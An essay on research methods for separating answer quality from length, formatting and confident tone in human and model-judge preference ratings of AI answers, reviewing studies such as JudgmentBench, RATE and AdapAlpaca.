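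Asking raters to suppose that two answers are equally long could even add a bias. Dafoe and colleagues warn against fixing a consequence of the factor under study, and length is partly a consequence of content. A rater might reason that if B took as many words as A to state fewer facts, B must be padded, and mark it down. This is the same collider problem as in a sample of equal-length pairs, but here it comes from the rater's reasoning.

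Adding more suppositions soon runs into another limit, because a vignette with many fixed details can become implausible. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a Western European democracy that uses Sharia law in criminal trials. Raters may likewise struggle to imagine two answers that are equally long, well researched and well laid out when one plainly shows less knowledge.

The accident in the assassination story suggests a different wording:

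> We gave each answer a word limit at random. The limit was 250 words for the first answer and 150 for the second.

To tell raters truthfully that the length limits were set by lottery, the researcher has to draw the limits before generating the answers. Raters then have less reason to read length as a sign of effort, but they might give the shorter answer credit for coping with a tight limit, which is a new bias. Something similar may have happened when Dafoe and colleagues described an employer that gave out childcare places by lottery. People still formed different beliefs about the firm depending on whether they had won, perhaps because losers assumed there were few places and winners assumed there were many.

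A placebo test can show whether any of these wordings has failed. The researcher shows some raters an answer and others the same answer with padding. The researcher then asks everyone to suppose the answers are the same length and to rate how carefully the writer checked the facts. Both versions contain the same facts, so the ratings should match. If raters give the padded version more credit for careful checking, they are still drawing conclusions from its length.

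Some raters may be unable to imagine the alternative but will still pick an answer because the form requires one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they did not really hold. Survey answers change a great deal when "I don't know" becomes an option, so a question that asks raters to imagine responses of equal length should offer "I can't tell". The paper also recommends repeating items and varying equivalent wordings. If "suppose A had been as short as B" and "suppose B had been as long as A" give very different results, raters are answering two different questions.

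### Asking about one criterion at a time

A narrower question avoids hypotheticals:

> Which answer has fewer factual errors: the first, the second, or neither? Look up any claim you are unsure of. A dull or badly organized answer can still be free of errors.

Asking raters to judge accuracy alone works only if they can separate it from their general impression of the answer. Psychologists call the failure to do so the halo effect. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed people one of two videotaped interviews with the same college instructor, who was warm in one and cold in the other. People who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating.

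In 2023, Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect when they had raters check AI answers for errors. As an attention check, they included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. An accurate recipe for sloe gin, for example, would be irrelevant to a question about changing a tire, but it wouldn't be false. The instructions explained this distinction, told raters to judge each criterion separately where possible, and asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Raters still marked the mismatched answers down for factual errors and for contradicting themselves. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters decided early that an answer was bad and then expected to find errors in it.

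Raters did not mark the same answers down for repetition, refusal or formatting. Those faults are easier to spot than factual errors, so first impressions may influence ratings most when evidence is hardest to get. If so, accuracy is one of the criteria most at risk, even though it is often the one researchers want to isolate when they study AI answers.

Correlated ratings are weaker evidence of a halo than ratings of mismatched answers. In *SurveyLens*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026) had experts compare long AI-written literature reviews and vote separately on outline, content and references. Votes on content picked the same winner as votes on outline 69.4% of the time, and the same winner as votes on references 55.6% of the time. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that headings and section titles influenced the votes on content. They may be right, but a system that plans a review well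 may also write better content. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, distinguish an illusory halo, which comes from the rater's bias, from a true halo, which comes from a real overlap between the criteria. Putting an accurate answer under the wrong prompt is a better test because it doesn't introduce any errors into the answer.

Wu and Aji used 40 everyday questions to test whether judging answers on separate criteria reduces the influence of length. GPT-4 wrote 12 kinds of answer to each question, at about 50 or 100 words, and the researchers edited them where necessary. Some answers were correct and others contained factual or language errors. Crowd workers, a panel of experts and GPT-4 first picked the better answer overall, and later judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately.

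Their ratings make it possible to work out how often a long answer with about three minor factual errors would beat a short answer with none:

| Judges | Asked which answer is better | Asked which is more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 59% | 60% |
| Experts | 49% | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 28% |

Asking about accuracy separately reversed GPT-4's verdict but barely changed the other judges' verdicts. On that question, crowd workers also gave short answers with several major errors almost the same score as short correct ones (955 and 963 points). Wu and Aji titled that part of their results "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!" Their 2025 version still reports a significant improvement for language models and none for crowd workers.

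The test put people at a disadvantage to GPT-4. GPT-4 received an independent query for each of the three criteria, while people answered all three questions on one form, where an impression could carry over from one to the next. The minor errors were mostly made-up names and wrong numbers, which a reader can't spot without looking them up. Crowd workers had to wait 20 seconds before submitting, which is hardly long enough to check anything. The result shows that a narrower question doesn't help raters who lack the knowledge or time to answer it, but separate criteria could still help other raters.

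If each rater judges only one criterion, their answer to one question can't influence their answer to another, but their first impression can still bias their rating. Getting raters to think analytically may reduce that bias. In *Reducing the Halo Effect by Stimulating Analytic Thinking*, participants who did abstract reasoning puzzles or a writing task before evaluating a person were less biased by an irrelevant trait. Puzzles may not have the same effect on ratings of AI answers, but an inexpensive pilot could test this.

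The criterion also needs a clear definition. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Repeating the question won't reveal these differences, since each rater can consistently apply a different meaning, but asking a few raters to explain the criterion in their own words might. A rubric, the kind of checklist that *JudgmentBench* compares with preference votes, is one way to define the criterion.

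A researcher can test whether raters' general impression of an answer affects their accuracy scores by including some accurate answers paired with the wrong prompts and some fluent answers with planted errors. If raters give the mismatched answers lower accuracy scores, their general impression is affecting those scores, and if they miss the planted errors, they aren't checking the facts.

### Asking about length separately

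A study can also ask raters about the nuisance attribute itself. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human judgments, had raters score verbosity separately from quality, on a scale from 1 (as concise as possible) to 5 (particularly long or wordy for what the prompt requested). An answer to a yes-or-no question is succinct if it just says "yes" and verbose if it also restates the question and explains itself. Unlike a word count, this scale can therefore give different scores to two answers of the same length if they respond to different prompts.

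But an answer counts as verbose on this scale whether its length comes from repetition or from useful detail. In the two-facts example, the scale would not distinguish A's 40 words of padding from the 60 words that state its extra facts. A study that treats only padding as a nuisance needs a different question, such as this one:

> How much of this answer could someone delete without losing anything useful: none, a little, about half, or most of it?

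Confident tone is harder to ask about. Hosking and colleagues asked, "How assertive and persuasive is the response?" An answer can be persuasive because it gives good reasons, so the ratings may reflect quality as well as tone. Raters also tended to find answers in simple language less assertive. A more direct question about tone would be, "How certain does the writer sound, whether or not they are right?"

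Separate ratings of an attribute such as wordiness give the analyst a measure for later adjustment, which requires only that raters can perceive the attribute. Researchers might also hope that raters who can complain about wordiness separately will leave it out of their overall vote. That is a bigger assumption, and raters could instead give wordiness more weight, because being asked about it suggests that it matters.

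Hosking and colleagues found signs of this kind of priming. One group of raters checked answers for errors and then scored their overall quality. In almost every case, their scores correlated more closely with the errors than did the scores of the group that never saw the list of errors. We would expect some of this difference even without priming, because the error checkers had marked the errors themselves, and someone who dislikes an answer may be harsh in both marking errors and scoring quality.

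The average scores also changed. Without the list, the Falcon model's answers scored highest of the five sources, at 3.79 out of 5, and human-written reference texts came third, at 3.62. With the list, Falcon fell to 3.66, behind a model called MPT, and the reference texts fell to last place, at 3.50. The error checkers had found more factual inconsistencies with the prompt and more irrelevant material in both Falcon's answers and the reference texts than in MPT's answers. No average moved by more than 0.13 points, so some of the reordering could be chance, but a difference that small would be enough to reorder a close leaderboard.

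It is safest to have different people rate the nuisance attribute, as Hosking and colleagues did for assertiveness. If the same people must both vote and rate length, they should vote first and be unable to change their vote afterwards. They may still learn after a few items what the study is about. Researchers can check for this by asking only half the raters about length. If length predicts votes more strongly in that half, the question has drawn attention to length, while if it predicts them less strongly, raters may be correcting for it.

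### Showing plain text or playing audio

Changing the display asks less of the rater's self-control. Nobody has to ignore bullet points that they can't see. For plain text, the researcher removes headings, bullets, bold type and emoji from both answers and shows them in the same font, perhaps with a short note:

> Both answers appear as plain text. Please judge what they say.

Removing the formatting assumes that it carried no meaning. That is reasonable for the two answers about eggs, but not for a table of doses or a block of code, where the layout is part of the answer. Removal can also leave traces. The longer egg answer keeps its title and the labels "Shelf life" and "Storage", so it reads like a damaged list. It is also still nearly three times as long as the other answer, and its tone is as confident as before.

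Plain text has failed if other raters, seeing only the stripped versions, can guess which answer used to have formatting, or if the stripped answers have become hard to follow. Comparing votes on formatted and plain versions separately for recipes, code and ordinary questions would show where the layout helped readers.

Audio removes the visual layout altogether, and it also prevents raters from seeing at a glance which answer is longer:

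> You will hear two answers. Play each one to the end before you rate them.

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, compared how length affects ratings of written and spoken answers. They took 100 exchanges between people and language models, each with two answers, and had a speech program read the answers aloud. After exclusions, 94 people rated either the written or the spoken versions from 1 to 100, with about nine ratings for each answer. Both groups received the answers one after the other, and listeners had to hear each one in full.

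Longer answers got higher ratings from both readers and listeners, but the same increase in length raised ratings by 4.92 points in text and 3.52 in audio. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the effect in audio was still more than two-thirds as large as in text. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that length matters less to listeners because they can't skim an answer or judge it by its size on the screen. Listeners can still notice an answer's length from the time it takes to hear.

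Audio also changed much more than the effect of length. The two groups preferred the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Noise in both sets of ratings must explain some of the disagreement, but the pattern suggests that something else contributed. The preferred answer changed for 68% of prompts that made sense only in light of the previous turn, compared with 35% of prompts that stood alone. In their written reasons, listeners more often mentioned the user and help, while readers more often mentioned detail. A researcher who switches to audio to control length may therefore measure a different preference.

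Listening also takes longer, at 136 seconds per comparison against 79 for reading. Both listeners and readers rated whichever answer came second about 2.6 points higher, so the order has to vary at random. The voice is another nuisance attribute. In smaller follow-up tests with 30 prompts, sensitivity to length differed between synthetic voices, and it was close to zero when people also heard the earlier conversation instead of reading it. These results all come from synthetic speech reading text that models had written for the screen, and a human voice or an answer written to be spoken might give different results.

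Audio is the right way to collect judgments for a product that people will use by voice. If people will read the product's answers instead, audio works better as a check on a sample of pairs. When the winner changes between text and audio, the researcher can test whether length was the reason by shortening the longer answer and showing both versions of it in text.

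## Building pairs that match in length and formatting

Researchers can choose, write or edit answers so that each pair matches in length and formatting before anyone votes. Raters then don't have to ignore differences in either. But changing an answer's length or layout usually changes something else as well.

### Selecting pairs that already match

A researcher with a large stock of answers can keep only the pairs of similar length. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), two outputs matched if their word counts differed by at most 10% of their average, so answers of 190 and 210 words would just qualify.

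That study compared language models personalized to different tastes, with other language models as judges. In length-matched pairs, a "Librarian" model beat a "Literary" model 54 of 55 times when the judge had the Librarian taste, but only 5 of 49 times when the judge had the Literary taste. The small length differences that remained within pairs are unlikely to explain such a large reversal. The reversal held when the researchers also required similar reading levels (33 of 33 and 3 of 34), but that requirement removed 30% to 40% of the pairs.

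The researchers warn that their matched pairs are a selected subset, and that matching does not identify a causal effect free of length's influence. As the earlier examples showed, two responses of equal length can contain different amounts of padding, and the matched pairs can cover an unusual mix of prompts.

A percentage tolerance can also be too loose for long answers. In the two-facts example, each extra word added 0.004 to the log-odds of a vote. A 10% tolerance allows a 20-word difference on a 200-word answer, which would turn an even contest into 52% to 48%. On a 1,000-word answer it allows 100 words, enough to make the split 60% to 40%. If the better answers also tend to be the longer ones within the tolerance, some of the original bias remains after matching.

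### Generating to a word target

When too few pairs match, a researcher can have a language model write new answers to a set length. Models often miss a word target, so somebody has to count the words and try again. *JudgmentBench* automated this. It accepted an output within 5% of the target, and otherwise multiplied the requested word count by the target divided by the actual count. If the target is 3,000 words and a request for 3,000 produces 2,500, the next request is for 3,000 × 3,000 / 2,500 = 3,600 words. The multiplier was limited to between 0.8 and 1.25 so that one bad attempt couldn't change the next request too much.

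A benchmark that tests many models needs reference answers in several lengths. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* adapts AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with one fixed set of reference answers. For the adapted version, AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 wrote five references for each prompt, one in each 200-word range from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge then compares a 320-word answer with the reference in the 200–400 range.

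The reasoning behind AdapAlpaca divides an answer's quality into two parts. Desirability is the probability that a judge will accept the answer. It depends on things like correctness, consistency and toxicity, and by definition it does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. The researchers estimate it as a conditional entropy:

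H(Z | X) = H(X, Z) − H(X)

X stands for the prompts and Z for the answers, both converted to vectors of numbers. The formula subtracts the entropy of the prompts alone from the entropy of prompts and answers together.

To test the division, the researchers varied one part at a time, with GPT-4 as both writer and main judge. Pasting an answer three times in a row tripled its length without adding information, and the result lost to the original more often than not. Biased, illogical and toxic answers also lost, although the researchers had regenerated them until their entropy was within 0.005 of the original's. When they asked only for more or less detail, the detailed answers beat the originals, which beat the concise ones.

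This is good evidence that GPT-4 favors information but weaker evidence that it doesn't favor length, because a text repeated three times is obviously defective. The padded-pair test described earlier used fluent elaboration instead of repetition, and three language models did favor the padded versions.

The researchers also collected votes from 25 people who worked in technology and knew about language models. The table shows how often people preferred GPT-4's answers under three instructions, first against the fixed reference and then against a reference of similar length.

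| Instruction to GPT-4 | Wins against fixed reference | Wins against reference of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% |

Matching moved all three figures towards 50%. It also narrowed the gap between GPT-4's verdicts and people's from 3–5 points to about 1. Yet concise answers still lost seven times out of ten. One reason may be that the ranges are too wide for short answers. A 60-word answer and a 180-word reference both fall between 0 and 200 words, though the reference is three times as long. Between 800 and 1,000 words, the longer text can exceed the shorter by at most 25%. Ranges that widen in proportion to length would match short answers more closely.

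AdapAlpaca also shrinks the measured gain from DPO, which trains a model directly on votes. DPO made the answers of three TÜLU 2 models about 80 words longer. It raised their win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points against the fixed references, but by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points against references of similar length. In log-odds, which suit such low win rates better, matching length removed between a third and a half of the gain. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, so they don't show how much of the gain people would have noticed.

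The researchers argue that matching lengths beforehand is more reliable than correcting for length afterwards. As evidence, they cite a difference of 7 to 24 points between the length-adjusted win rates of Dubois and colleagues and win rates from human votes. But the human win rates came from unadjusted votes on answers of unequal length, so they include the length effect that the adjustment is supposed to remove. A large gap could therefore mean either that the adjustment is wrong or that it is working.

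### Giving both answers the same layout

Stripping the markup from both answers removes most visible differences in formatting, but also any meaning the layout carried. The alternative is to give both answers the same layout. In JudgmentBench, every output followed the same formatting rules, whatever its intended quality. The rules required a descriptive title, a framing passage of one to three sentences, numbered sections with bold headings, and a closing element such as a summary table. The researchers refined the layout over two rounds with the help of comments from an experienced attorney.

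Two answers written under the same formatting rules can still contain different amounts of formatting. If one answer is twice as long as the other, they cannot have both the same number of headings and the same number per hundred words. It therefore makes sense to match length first and then formatting.

A simple program is safer than a language model for changing the formatting of existing answers. A program can delete the symbols that mark headings and bold type without changing the words. A language model that turns bullets into a paragraph has to add connecting phrases, and may also add or drop a point. A researcher can check the conversion by removing all the markup from both versions and comparing the remaining words, since any difference is an edit to the content.

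### Rewriting an attribute and then rewriting it back

A counterfactual rewrite is a version of an answer in which one attribute has changed and everything else is meant to stay the same. Language models can easily produce thousands of these, but they also correct spelling, smooth the grammar and shift the tone without being asked. Comparing the original with its rewrite therefore also measures the effect of these extra changes.

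Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, remove much of this error by rewriting twice. They measured how reward models respond to an attribute, but the same procedure can produce pairs for human raters. For a long answer, the steps are:

1. Ask a language model to shorten the answer and change nothing else.
2. Ask it to lengthen the shortened version, again changing nothing else.
3. Compare the two rewrites with each other and leave the original out.

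Both texts in the comparison have now been through the rewriter, so both have its corrected spelling and its habits of phrasing. Write R for the reward model's score, y for the original, and Re(y, w) for a rewrite of y with the attribute set to w, where 1 means long and 0 means short. The two estimates for one long answer are:

single rewrite: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

double rewrite: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

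For a short answer, the rewriter lengthens first and shortens second. Averaging over all the answers gives the estimated effect of length.

Reber and colleagues used an artificial test to show what the second rewrite achieves. They measured how much starting a movie review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which should be almost not at all. They then put typos in 30% of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews began with "It" and scored −7.6. The first rewrite changed the opening to "Great" but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. The second rewrite restored the "It" but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes it appear that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 7.6 − 5.6 = 2.0 points. Comparing the two rewrites, which are both free of typos, shows no effect. Over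 the whole set of reviews, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single-rewrite estimate moved away from zero.

Reber and colleagues ran a similar test for length, using a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model. As they increased the share of long reviews that were positive, a plain comparison of long and short reviews showed a growing effect of length. The single-rewrite estimate began near zero and drifted, while the double-rewrite estimate didn't change. On real reward models, plain comparisons also gave much larger effects of length than double rewriting did. They suggest that much of the reported length bias in reward models may come from how people measured it.

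Their proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that the effect of those changes on the score simply adds to the effect of the attribute. The first assumption is reasonable for typos but harder to defend for length. Suppose a 200-word answer states six facts. The rewriter shortens it to 100 words and keeps four of them, then adds 100 words of padding. The two rewrites state the same four facts and differ only in padding, as a study of length requires. But if the original is a 100-word answer with four facts, the rewriter may add two new facts when it lengthens the answer, then delete them when it shortens it again. The two rewrites then differ by two facts, so double rewriting hasn't isolated length.

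When length is the nuisance attribute, it is safer to start with long answers and forbid new facts in the second rewrite. The researcher should still compare the facts in the two versions, because the rewriter may add new ones anyway.

Double rewriting also checks the rewriter. If it changes only the intended attribute, a reward model should give the originals and twice-rewritten versions similar scores. When Reber and colleagues rewrote conversational answers for sentiment, the scores shifted, so the rewriter had changed something else. Similar scores would be less informative, because a reward model might give an answer the same score even if a caveat were missing.

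Rewriting is cheap, at about $60 for both rewrites of 25,000 movie reviews. But raters see only the rewriter's prose. If the original model writes badly or unusually well, votes on two rewrites may not show how people would respond to its own long and short answers.

### Reversing which legal document is longer

JudgmentBench shows what can go wrong when quality and length rise together, and how far new pairs can fix the problem. It tested whether lawyers judge legal work better by comparing two documents or by scoring each one against a rubric. To have a known quality ordering to test against, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write excellent, good and intermediate documents for each of 30 legal tasks. The prompts differed only in a profile that set six dimensions, including precision, completeness and nuance, to the chosen level.

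Fifty-one lawyers made a total of 1,530 comparisons between documents of different quality levels. They picked the higher-quality document 66.9% of the time, but the higher-quality document was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. In a typical task, the excellent documents were about twice as long as the intermediate ones and 1.38 times as long as the good ones.

Regression could not separate the effects of length and quality, because the higher-quality document was shorter in only about 11 of the 1,530 comparisons. Any estimate of how lawyers judge quality apart from length would have depended on those few. Grouping the comparisons by word gap did not help either. Lawyers picked the higher-quality document 64.0% of the time in the quarter with the smallest gaps, 65.7% in the quarter with the largest, and 67.1% and 70.7% in the two middle quarters. They may have noticed which document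 was longer and paid less attention to how much longer it was.

The researchers therefore made new pairs in which the lower-quality document was longer. They kept each excellent document and had Claude rewrite its competitor from the same prompt, with a word target added:

T = 2w_E − w_B

Here w_E is the length of the excellent document and w_B is the original length of its competitor. If the excellent document has 2,000 words and the competitor had 1,000, the competitor's target length is 3,000 words, so the excellent document goes from being 1,000 words longer than its competitor to being 1,000 words shorter.

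Twelve of the original lawyers returned and made 300 judgments on pairs they had judged before, with the new competitor replacing the old one.

| Excellent document against | Judgments | Wins when longer | Wins when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall drop was 26.7 points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1). Excellent documents went from winning well over half the time to winning less than half.

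### Splitting the advantage into length and the rest

To estimate how much of the original advantage went with length, the researchers used a simple model. Let L be the part that comes with being longer, and Q the part that comes from everything else. Reversing the lengths changes the sign of L and leaves Q alone:

before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2L = 0.266, so L is 13.3 points. Adding them gives 1 + 2Q = 1.140, so Q is 7.0 points. The excellent documents had a 20.3-point advantage over an even split, and about 66% of it was associated with length. Under the model, they would win 57.0% of the time at equal lengths.

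The 95% interval is 5.7 to 20.5 points for the length part and 0.7 to 13.2 for the remainder, so length could account for anything from a little under half of the advantage to nearly all of it. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the researchers calculated these intervals by resampling the 12 lawyers and did not allow for the possibility that judgments on the same task resemble each other.

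The split also assumes that being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. Doing the same calculation in log-odds makes little difference, giving an implied win rate at equal lengths of 57.5% instead of 57.0%. How lawyers perceive length matters more. Adding 1,000 words doubles a 1,000-word document but makes a 2,000-word document only 50% longer. If lawyers respond to ratios, the excellent documents gained more from being longer than they later lost from being shorter. With the typical length ratios in the study, the remainder then falls from 7 points to about 4. If being shorter instead hurts twice as much as being longer helps, the remainder rises to 11.4 points.

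Regeneration may also have changed more than length. To overtake an excellent document by the same margin, a typical intermediate document had to grow to about three times its original size, and it may have gained useful analysis as well as words. If, for example, the new material was worth 10 points in votes, the true length part would be 8.3 points and the remainder 12.0. If Claude instead added dull padding that lawyers disliked, the error would be in the opposite direction. The researchers accept that their split cannot distinguish length bias from real quality, and note that good legal work often needs more words to deal with exceptions and ambiguity.

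A third version of each competitor, as long as the excellent document, would test the symmetry directly. If the excellent document won much more or less than 57% of those comparisons, the model would be wrong. About 400 independent judgments would give an 80% chance of distinguishing 57% from an even split. Having some lawyers judge the original pairs again at the same time would also help, because the "before" votes came from an earlier round and standards may have shifted since.

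### What the reversal does to the case against rubrics

Before the reversal, comparisons looked far better than rubrics. The researchers pooled the lawyers' judgments on each task and measured how well each method reproduced the intended order of quality, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Comparisons scored 0.908 and rubrics scored 0.150. The gap was smaller for individual judgments. Comparisons favored the higher-quality document 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes each, compared with 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

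Yet someone who always picked the longer document, without reading either one, would have agreed with the intended order 99.3% of the time. Pooling makes this worse because it cancels out individual lawyers' random mistakes but not a preference that most of them share, so a mild preference for length could produce a nearly perfect ranking. It may also explain why the comparisons were fast, since checking which document is longer takes almost no time.

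If length accounts for 66% of the advantage in all 1,530 comparisons, as it does in the 300, comparisons would favor the higher-quality document about 56% of the time at equal lengths, less than 2 percentage points above the rubrics. But the rubrics might also favor it less often at equal lengths, because a longer document has more chances to earn points for covering an issue. The researchers reversed the lengths only for comparisons. Until someone scores the long, lower-quality documents against the rubrics, the study cannot show which method is better at recognizing quality independent of length.

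### What a length limit can remove

Lengthening the weaker answer may add content, and cutting the longer one may remove it. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, measured what cutting removes. Han was training a model to write in a shorter, plainer style and wanted to separate the effect of short training texts from the effect of the style. One set of 519 control texts for training were ordinary long answers, each cut at the end of a sentence to the length of its counterpart in the new style. No raters compared these texts, but a researcher could easily use the same method to make matched pairs.

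As a match in length, it worked almost perfectly. The median difference was 16 characters. The cut versions were very different answers, though:

| Share of texts containing | Full answers | Cut answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 51.5% | 23.5% |
| Lists | 58.0% | 15.2% |
| Clarifying questions | 33.7% | 8.7% |
| Requests for more information | 25.4% | 7.1% |

According to Han, an answer commits to a position at the start and adds qualifications and questions later, so cutting from the end makes it sound more confident. A researcher who matched lengths this way would introduce a difference in confident tone.

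Han then built short texts that kept the hedges and questions. Their median length was 153 characters, and 59.9% contained a hedge. But a short answer that keeps its question usually has to end with it, and 15.2% of these texts ended with a question, compared with 4.6% of the full answers. Raters might well prefer an answer that ends by inviting a reply, or find it evasive, so the change had introduced another difference that could affect ratings.

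The content a short answer omits can matter more than its style. Han also examined investment advice, where Korean industry rules call for warnings such as the possible loss of principal. By the stricter of two automatic measures, the original model gave 27.6% of the applicable warnings and the short-style model gave 6.1%. When Han asked both models for the same length, the gap shrank to 3 to 5 percentage points at 400 and 800 characters and was too small to detect at 100 and 200. A length limit alone therefore reproduced most of the loss in the original model, which had never learned the short style. Raters who compare two 200-character financial answers may be choosing between answers that both lack the warnings.

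Han assigned these lengths by instruction and left the models room to finish their sentences, because a hard cut would have removed any warning at the end. The analysis grouped answers by requested length rather than actual length. This avoids the selection that comes from retrying until an output has the right length. However, it matches lengths less closely, so a study that needs close pairs may still have to retry, and should then report how many attempts it discarded.

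### Checking pairs before raters see them

A researcher should measure the finished texts rather than assume the model followed instructions. Han's model kept switching into Chinese, and telling it not to changed nothing, but blocking Chinese characters during generation reduced the share of affected texts from 17.1% to zero. Han also set the pass marks for the hedged texts before building them. When the first attempt failed one, Han changed how the texts were built and kept the pass mark the same.

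The first check is on length. Besides measuring the typical gap, it helps to count how often the better answer is the longer one, which should be close to half the time. If every pair is within 5% but the better answer is always slightly longer, length can still be used to identify it.

Next, someone should list the facts, warnings, hedges and questions in each answer before and after editing. Simple searches can find most hedges and question marks, but comparing facts requires a reader, preferably one who doesn't know which version is the original. A missing fact is a reason to discard a pair meant to differ only in length, but in a study comparing answers under a word limit, that loss is part of what is being measured.

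Matching one attribute can leave others that reveal which answer is supposed to be better. JudgmentBench tested whether word counts, sentence and word length, reading level, lists and headings could predict lawyers' votes. The prediction model scored 0.67 on tasks left out of its training, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before collecting votes, a researcher can run a similar test that predicts the intended quality level instead. If headings and sentence length are enough to identify the answer meant to be better, raters can use them too.

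To check for traces of editing, a small group of people can look at pairs in which one answer has been edited and try to pick the edited one. Random guessing would get 60 or more out of 100 choices right less than 3% of the time, so a score that high suggests people can tell. In that case, passing both answers through the same rewriter may hide the difference.

It also helps to check that the paired documents still differ in quality as intended. Before the lawyers started, GPT-5.4 compared adjacent quality levels in JudgmentBench and preferred the higher level in 69 out of 100 cases for one pair of levels and 67 out of 100 for the other. It had been instructed not to reward length by itself, but nearly all the better documents were longer, so we can't tell from this result whether it followed that instruction. The same check is more informative after matching, because a judge can no longer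 succeed by picking the longer document.

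## Separating confident tone from correctness

Two answers that match in length and layout can still differ in how sure they sound. Matching their tone as well can remove information the rater needs. In the egg example, the "I think" in the shorter answer may be an honest warning that the advice could be wrong, which padding rarely provides.

Tone also tends to change when a researcher controls something else. Han's truncated texts lost many of their hedges, and a length penalty during training can make a model overconfident.

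### How much a hedge tells the rater

The better hedges track errors, the more information raters lose when the hedges are deleted. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%.

Suppose a rater who knows nothing about the subject sees one hedged and one unhedged answer, exactly one of which is right. If the answers' errors are independent and occur at those rates, the unhedged answer is right 73% of the time. A confident tone is therefore evidence of correctness for this rater, and telling them to ignore it would make their votes less accurate.

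The models hedged only about 17% of their answers, though, and 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. The wording scored 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Leaving out the key detail raised the error rate from 39.1% to 52.0%, but wrong answers contained hedges about as often as before (27.3% against 22.3%, a difference that could be chance).

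Some differences in tone reflect the chance of error, because whatever makes a model uncertain leads it both to hedge and to make mistakes. Others come from writing habits that have nothing to do with the question, and only these are plainly a nuisance.

Tone also differs from length in that hedging makes a right answer less useful but a wrong one less harmful, so no fixed bonus or penalty for hedging can suit both. The same problem limits what an arena can achieve by adjusting its votes for sentiment and emoji.

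### The same hedges in different places

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) kept the wording of hedges the same and changed which statements were hedged. Participants read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI model which puzzle piece to place. The participants couldn't see the board and had to decide from the model's message whether to accept its move. The model picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

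One group read messages that described the chosen piece without hedging. For a second group, the researchers used the answer key to hedge the messages for about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. For a third, they added the same hedges wherever the model's reported uncertainty was high.

| Hedges | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
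| On wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| Where the model reported uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |

The two hedged versions sounded about equally unsure, with confidence ratings of 58.5 and 56.6 out of 100, but only the well-placed hedges helped. In the third version, 69% of the hedges were on wrong moves, hardly better than the 64% expected from random placement. When a correct move was hedged, its acceptance fell from 87% to 49%.

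Each group had only about 42 people, and the third group's gap was reliably smaller than the second's but not the first's. People seem to respond to a hedge whether or not it is warranted, so a study that reports only how confident the answers sounded on average leaves out what matters most, which is whether the hedges were warranted.

### Asking a model for a different tone

The easiest way to vary tone is to ask the model for it. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues did this with system prompts, instructions that the model receives but the raters never see. One prompt told the model to answer cautiously, as if the topic were unfamiliar, and another told it to answer with authority, as if it knew the topic well. Two more varied the complexity of the language, and a baseline had no added instruction. Five models produced a total of 1,500 outputs.

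Separate groups of crowd workers scored quality, marked errors and rated assertiveness. The instructions might also change how many errors the answers actually contained, so the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The table shows the share of answers each group marked as factually wrong.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
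| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers marked fewer errors as the answers became more assertive, while the researchers found more. The crowd workers' shortfall relative to the researchers grew from about 5 points to 22. This is strong evidence that crowd workers' error counts can't be trusted when tone varies, but weaker evidence about tone alone, because the hidden instructions changed so much else.

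Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be false. Some also answered a different question. When one model was told to be cautious and asked how to make sloe gin, it said it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater may prefer the assertive answer because it gives the requested recipe, rather than because it sounds confident.

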